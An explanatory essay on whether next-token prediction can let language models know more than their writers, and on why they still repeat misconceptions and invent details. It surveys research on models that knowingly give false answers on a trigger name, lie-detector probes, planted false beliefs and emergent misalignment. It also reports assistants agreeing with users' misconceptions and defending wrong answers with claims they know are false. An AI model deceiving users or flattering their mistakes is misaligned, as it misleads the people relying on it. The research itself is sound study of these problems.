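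Zhang and colleagues set this problem aside in a footnote. They assume that prediction has already given chatbots their specialised knowledge and abilities, and that post-training doesn't need to add any. Evidence from 2025 that common post-training methods mostly make a base model's better answers more frequent gives this some support. If that were all post-training did, the discoveries of 2026 would count as achievements of prediction that post-training brought out.

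For a long proof, it is hard to say whether reinforcement learning brings out an ability or creates one. Suppose a proof has 50 difficult steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The base model could already do every step, but the proof would not exist without the later training, so either description is fair.

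If a proof checker picks the valid proofs out of a model's thousands of attempts, the success is partly due to the checker. A fair test of prediction would compare the base model with the post-trained version on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same checker.

Even that comparison may be confounded for a model trained on recent text, because the internet now contains a lot of writing by earlier AI systems that had their own post-training. A base model that predicts this text may pick up methods that reinforcement learning produced, just as Nardo's imagined model learns chess from Stockfish's games. Its advantage over people would then come from systems that already outperformed them.

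### Models trained only on old texts

Training on text from before computers avoids this problem, and it gives researchers a list of discoveries the writers hadn't made yet. The largest effort so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

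Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't work nearly as well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, notes that this prompt doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later events. The makers of talkie even avoided using modern AI to transcribe scanned pages, because it can insert present-day facts into old documents.

Knowledge from after the cutoff date can still get into a model trained on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model trained on text up to 1913 can answer questions about an event from 1950, later information has leaked into its training data. The models' loss on descriptions of events began to rise around their cutoff dates, as expected if the later events were new to them. The test is imperfect because a modern model chose the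 events and scored the answers, which favours events that modern models know.

*Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at ideas from after their cutoff. Its examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. This is a stricter version of Patel's thought experiment about a model trained on everything written up to 1900.

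A success would show that a model trained on text can discover something none of the text's writers had found, but not that the model was more capable than the people who made these discoveries. A failure would be hard to interpret, because talkie is smaller than modern models and was trained on far less text. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* described the question as still open in spring 2026, when the developers were planning a GPT-3-level model for that summer.

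Talkie was also tested on programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, with a few example programs in the prompt. In one problem, the model is shown a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters and has to write the function that decodes it. Solving this takes more than recalling old text, but it tests learning from examples in the prompt, which is easier than making a discovery.

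Post-training can also spoil these experiments. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's own listing, the conversational version of talkie was trained with reinforcement learning, with another language model judging its answers. If the judge was a modern model, talkie may have picked up some modern knowledge from its preferences. The project also released the base model and a second base model with the same design and amount of training, but trained on modern text, so other researchers can make the cleaner comparison.

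GPT-1900 is a language model that started with 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developers trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on the developers' physics test. However well that score measures the model's reasoning, the developers chose the observations for training already knowing which ones would turn out to matter, something physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves.

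## What better-than-human prediction implies about truthfulness

If a model predicts text better than people do, it may know things that the writers didn't, and its statements might then be truer than theirs. To predict a writer's mistake, a model has to know something about the mistake, and sometimes it has to know the right answer too. A model that predicts many writers well may therefore know more than any of them.

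Each step can fail. A model may predict a mistake without having learned the right answer, or it may learn the mistake as fact. It may also have learned the right answer and still write the mistake, because the writer would have made it.

### The actress and her character's mistakes

Yudkowsky wrote in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that developers train GPT models to predict human errors, which is different from training them to imitate those errors. He imagined an observer who knows someone well enough to predict which errors that person will make. If she then plays that person as an actress, she makes the same errors on purpose, so reproducing them doesn't mean she is equally error-prone.

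At least one real network, Maia-2, resembles the actress. It predicts weak players' blunders in chess, yet it still had enough information to find the good move. But Yudkowsky's example starts with an actress who is more capable than her character. It shows that someone playing a role can make a mistake knowingly, but it doesn't show that everything that predicts mistakes can recognize them as mistakes.

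Kulveit replied that there are roughly two kinds of error, systematic and random. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the faulty process that produced it. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. He thought a model with limited computation would often waste it by trying to predict his errors at all.

When subtracting, some children always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so they write 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14. A model that has learned this rule can predict 26 in the same way the child gets it, without working out 14, so its correct prediction is no evidence that it can subtract.

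Suppose a child subtracts correctly but writes a random wrong digit one time in ten. A model that can't subtract gives all ten digits equal probability, so its loss is 3.32 bits per digit. A model that can subtract gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is 0.79 bits. No predictor can do better, since the slips have no pattern. So errors a model can't predict may lead it to learn the truth, though it may learn nothing about the truth from those it predicts perfectly.

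To predict text by both kinds of children, the model would need both methods, much as it needed both answers to the racket-and-ball puzzle. It would then be able to subtract, but next-token training would not mark one method as correct and the other as a mistake.

### Random errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether networks prefer correct answers when their training text contradicts itself. Each of 5,000 math problems appeared in the text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some versions of the text, while in others all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

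Krestnikov compared the probability a network gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the error-making program could have produced. A network that only matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the combined probability.

| Weights in the network | Correct solution's share, random errors | Correct solution's share, one false rule |
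|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these networks preferred correct solutions, and only when the errors were random. The smaller networks scored low partly because they gave a lot of probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text. When the errors followed a rule, the correct solutions' shares were slightly below 50 per cent, mainly because the false solutions were shorter and therefore more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones got between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

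Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would have greatly exaggerated the preference for truth. With random errors, the 86-million-weight network rated the correct solution above the particular wrong one in its training text 87.4 per cent of the time. But when an error can take a dozen forms, each form is improbable, so the correct solution can get the higher rating even if the network only matches frequencies.

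A consistent false rule didn't always do as well as the correct one. One that changed only the first multiplication in a solution did slightly worse, and the correct solutions' share was 55.6 per cent in the largest network. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In networks with between 418 million and 3 billion weights, making the choice of error predictable from the problem lowered the correct share from about 55 per cent to about 43 per cent.

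A perfect predictor of this text would also score 50 per cent, so the largest network was predicting imperfectly when it favoured correct solutions. That is a problem for the idea that better prediction leads to truth. However, these networks were trained only on exercises. In ordinary text, a false rule for subtraction would conflict with bank statements and shop receipts, so learning the correct rule as well would improve a model's predictions.

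### When 70 per cent of writers are wrong

Suppose 70 per cent of people complete the sentence "The hottest planet in the solar system is" with "Mercury", because it is closest to the Sun. The other 30 per cent write "Venus", which is correct because its thick atmosphere traps heat. The best prediction gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.7 and "Venus" 0.3, so training penalizes a model for being more truthful than the writers, as with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

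At temperature 1, the best predictor writes "Mercury" 70 per cent of the time, and at a temperature near zero it always writes "Mercury". Lowering the temperature can cancel errors that writers make independently, as it did in chess, but not an error that most writers share.

The model may have learned from other pages that the surface of Venus is about 460 °C and that Mercury reaches only about 430 °C, and it may predict those figures correctly wherever they appear. But when most people finish a sentence about the hottest planet with "Mercury", that is still the best prediction.

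A prompt that looks like a page from an astronomy textbook would make "Venus" much more likely, but only because the people who write such books know the answer. If no recognisable group of writers knows it, the user would have to prompt for the writing of someone like Sutskever's imagined wise person.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of 817 questions in 38 categories (*MechELK*, 2026), checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Krestnikov cites its finding that they do, which is what we would expect from the example of the planets. But that finding is about an earlier generation of models, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

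### Facts that models have learned but fail to give

Many of newer models' factual errors are about things they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement, or to answer a question at the end of the passage. Completing the statement is very close to next-token prediction.

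Calderon and colleagues then asked four questions about each fact without the passage. Two questions reversed the direction, so a model had to identify both the club where Oasis played their first gig and the band that played its first gig at that club. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without written reasoning and 11 or 12 per cent with it. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages. It could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those it had stored, compared with 84.6 per cent for the most visited fifth.

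So a model can predict an encyclopedia article correctly and still get a plain question about it wrong. The questions tested facts from Wikipedia pages, not popular misconceptions, so the results can't be compared with TruthfulQA scores. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning helps models produce facts they otherwise miss, and that weaker models gain the most.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. They measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one:

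$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

Researchers scored answers using a model's output probabilities and, separately, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise right answers from the network's internal activity. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs using the output probabilities and in all eight using the probe.

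Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best method using output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first once the researchers added it to the list. Under a stricter test, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

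This is good evidence that what a model knows and what it writes can differ, but the practical gain was small. Always taking the model's most likely next token gave the right answer 21.2 per cent of the time, and using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden knowledge may just be knowledge a model can recall in some contexts but not others, so the right prompt might bring it out.

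Neither study shows that the models gave wrong answers to match a mistaken writer. The models had been through post-training, and they may have been bad at looking things up. To test the actress analogy directly, researchers need a model that plays someone who is wrong.

### Models that play someone who is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created 96 models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They used eight base models and 12 tasks. In the addition task, for example, models given the name "Bob" accepted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

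The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the right answer when the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes began to match Bob's answers instead.

In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe's score was how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy answers scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on Alice's hard answers and 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's own answers. This matters because people can only label questions they can answer, and would like a probe to work on questions they can't.

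Mallen and colleagues trained each model on Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's errors, so keeping track of the truth helped it predict. Ordinary prediction may lack this advantage. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises another doubt, about models trained to answer wrongly when a trigger appears. Such a model might represent its answer as false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

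Probe results are also ambiguous when researchers train the probes only on truthful answers, because the right answer is then the same as the answer the model is about to give, and a probe could be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that if such a probe scores below chance when the model lies, this doesn't show that the network no longer represents the right answer. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give.

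Role-play provides a test in which researchers don't have to teach the model the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. It used false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. On the scale of the study's probe, 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones.

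After training on 300 examples of a character's conversation, Llama 3.3 70B played the part fluently, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The researchers also had the model state one of these beliefs, then asked if it was sure, since many experts disagreed. It defended the false belief 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. These results make the model fairly similar to Yudkowsky's actress.

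More intensive training weakened the separation between the model and the character it played. After training with a method designed to instil a character, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe's score rose by 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a model on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, or harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. The probe's score rose by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims the researchers challenged. They acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible or likely a statement is.

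Predicting false text can also change what a model treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained further on documents that present a false claim as fact. Standard probes classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Stricter probes could still pick out most of the planted claims, but not the most plausible ones. A falsehood that appears throughout the training text with nothing to contradict it might be just as hard to detect.

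All these experiments depend on the researchers knowing the right answer, and usually on the model being able to give it in another context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, tests whether probes can recover a model's usual answer while it plays somewho disagrees with that answer, and discards any question that the ordinary assistant gets wrong. This is a sensible way to study lying, but it can't show whether a model has learned something that none of the people who wrote its training text knew. The orbit experiments are more relevant to that question. Their networks predicted extremely well without learning Newton's law in a form they could use elsewhere.

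### Why a strong predictor invents details

Someone who writes "I was born on" knows the date that comes next. A model without any clue to the date can do no better than give each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of 8.5 bits. A program that samples from this prediction will write a definite date and be wrong 364 times in 365. "I don't know" would be a bad prediction, because hardly anybody writes that about their own birthday. The model's probabilities show the uncertainty, but the reader sees only the date.

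Leo Gao explained the problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post that was circulating by December 2021. Behaviour cloning means training a program to do what a human demonstrator did, and next-token prediction is a version of it. Let $h$ stand for whatever the writer knew and the model doesn't. The probability of a text $x$ is then

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling a text from $P(x)$ is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as though the writer had seen what was guessed. The resulting text is therefore as confident as the writer's own would be, even though the model lacks the writer's information.

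The same problem affects how a model gathers information. A person who already knows the relevant facts asks few questions, so a model that copies that person also generates few, even if it has much less information. Conversely, a model with more information than the person it copies may gather facts it doesn't need, then ignore them and make the same poor decision as that person. Users might then conclude that the model has less information than it does.

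Gao expected the problem to persist in superhuman models. Better prediction leaves a model with fewer things to guess, but it can't supply private information. If the writer mentions a birthday party in the snow, a strong predictor might narrow the date to 90 days in winter. A birthday invented from that range would still be wrong 89 times in 90, but it would be more believable.

Gao calls such behaviour miscalibrated. The miscalibration is in the confidence of the sampled text, and the model's next-token probabilities may still be perfectly calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 30 per cent chance come next 30 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that good calibration in this sense leads a base model to make errors, even if its training text contains none.

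Their argument relies on the fact that recognising a valid statement is in some sense easier than producing one. If a model can't tell a person's real birthday from 364 false ones, it can't reliably generate the real one either. For facts with no pattern behind them, they prove that the error rate depends on the singleton rate $s$, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. With $N$ examples and 364 possible wrong answers, as for birthdays, it is almost certain that

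$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that next-token training tends to make small. If there are 100 million examples and 20 per cent of them are singletons, a well-calibrated base model will get at least about 18 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample, matters because Alan Turing found it to be a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays a model has to produce will be missing from that text.

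A program could avoid such errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict text poorly, because people write many other things. A model that matched error-free text exactly would also make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. For a realistic base model, achieving a low log loss conflicts with keeping the rate of false statements low.

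One invented detail can also lead to others, because a model continues from the text so far. Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Here too, the models wrote things they could identify as false. A likely reason is that people who give a firm answer usually go on to defend it.

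### What post-training adds and cannot guarantee

Post-training can reward a model for giving the true answer instead of the most common one. As with the racket-and-ball puzzle, reinforcement learning with an answer key would soon make "Venus" the model's usual answer.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can do this for facts in general. Without adding new facts, it trains a model to reliably give correct answers that it previously gave only rarely. But training can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces it. Some of the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so they would be hard to bring out this way.

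Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to admit uncertainty, since a consistently overconfident model should earn less reward, but this depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

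They propose telling the model how confident it should be to answer. If the required confidence is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95 per cent sure would gain half a point.

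Current post-training doesn't always achieve this. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also cite OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Later training can therefore make a model's probabilities a worse guide to what it knows, even while making its answers more useful.

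A more basic limit is that someone or something has to decide which answers are true. If people judge the answers and 70 per cent of them think Mercury is the hottest planet, their ratings will favour the misconception just as the original text did. Mallen and colleagues point out that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, probably because developers rely too heavily on human feedback. Gao warns that it is hard to write a reward that captures what people want and that a model can't exploit. The difficulty is greatest when a model contains knowledge that its judges lack, which is also when that knowledge would be most valuable.

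*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes changing the training data instead, to distinguish claims that somebody made from claims that are true. A model trained this way could give a high probability to "someone wrote that Mercury is the hottest planet" and a low one to "Mercury is the hottest planet". It would still have the information needed to predict ordinary text, and users could ask it directly about the world.

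This would address the gap between predicting what someone would write and stating a fact, but the proposal assumes that with enough data the model will explain what people write mainly through facts about the world. It also includes the caveat that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a statement labelled as fact will mean what people intend. For example, a model might learn to treat "this is true" as "experts would write this". It would then answer correctly wherever experts are right but repeat their mistakes, and there would be no answer key to reveal them.
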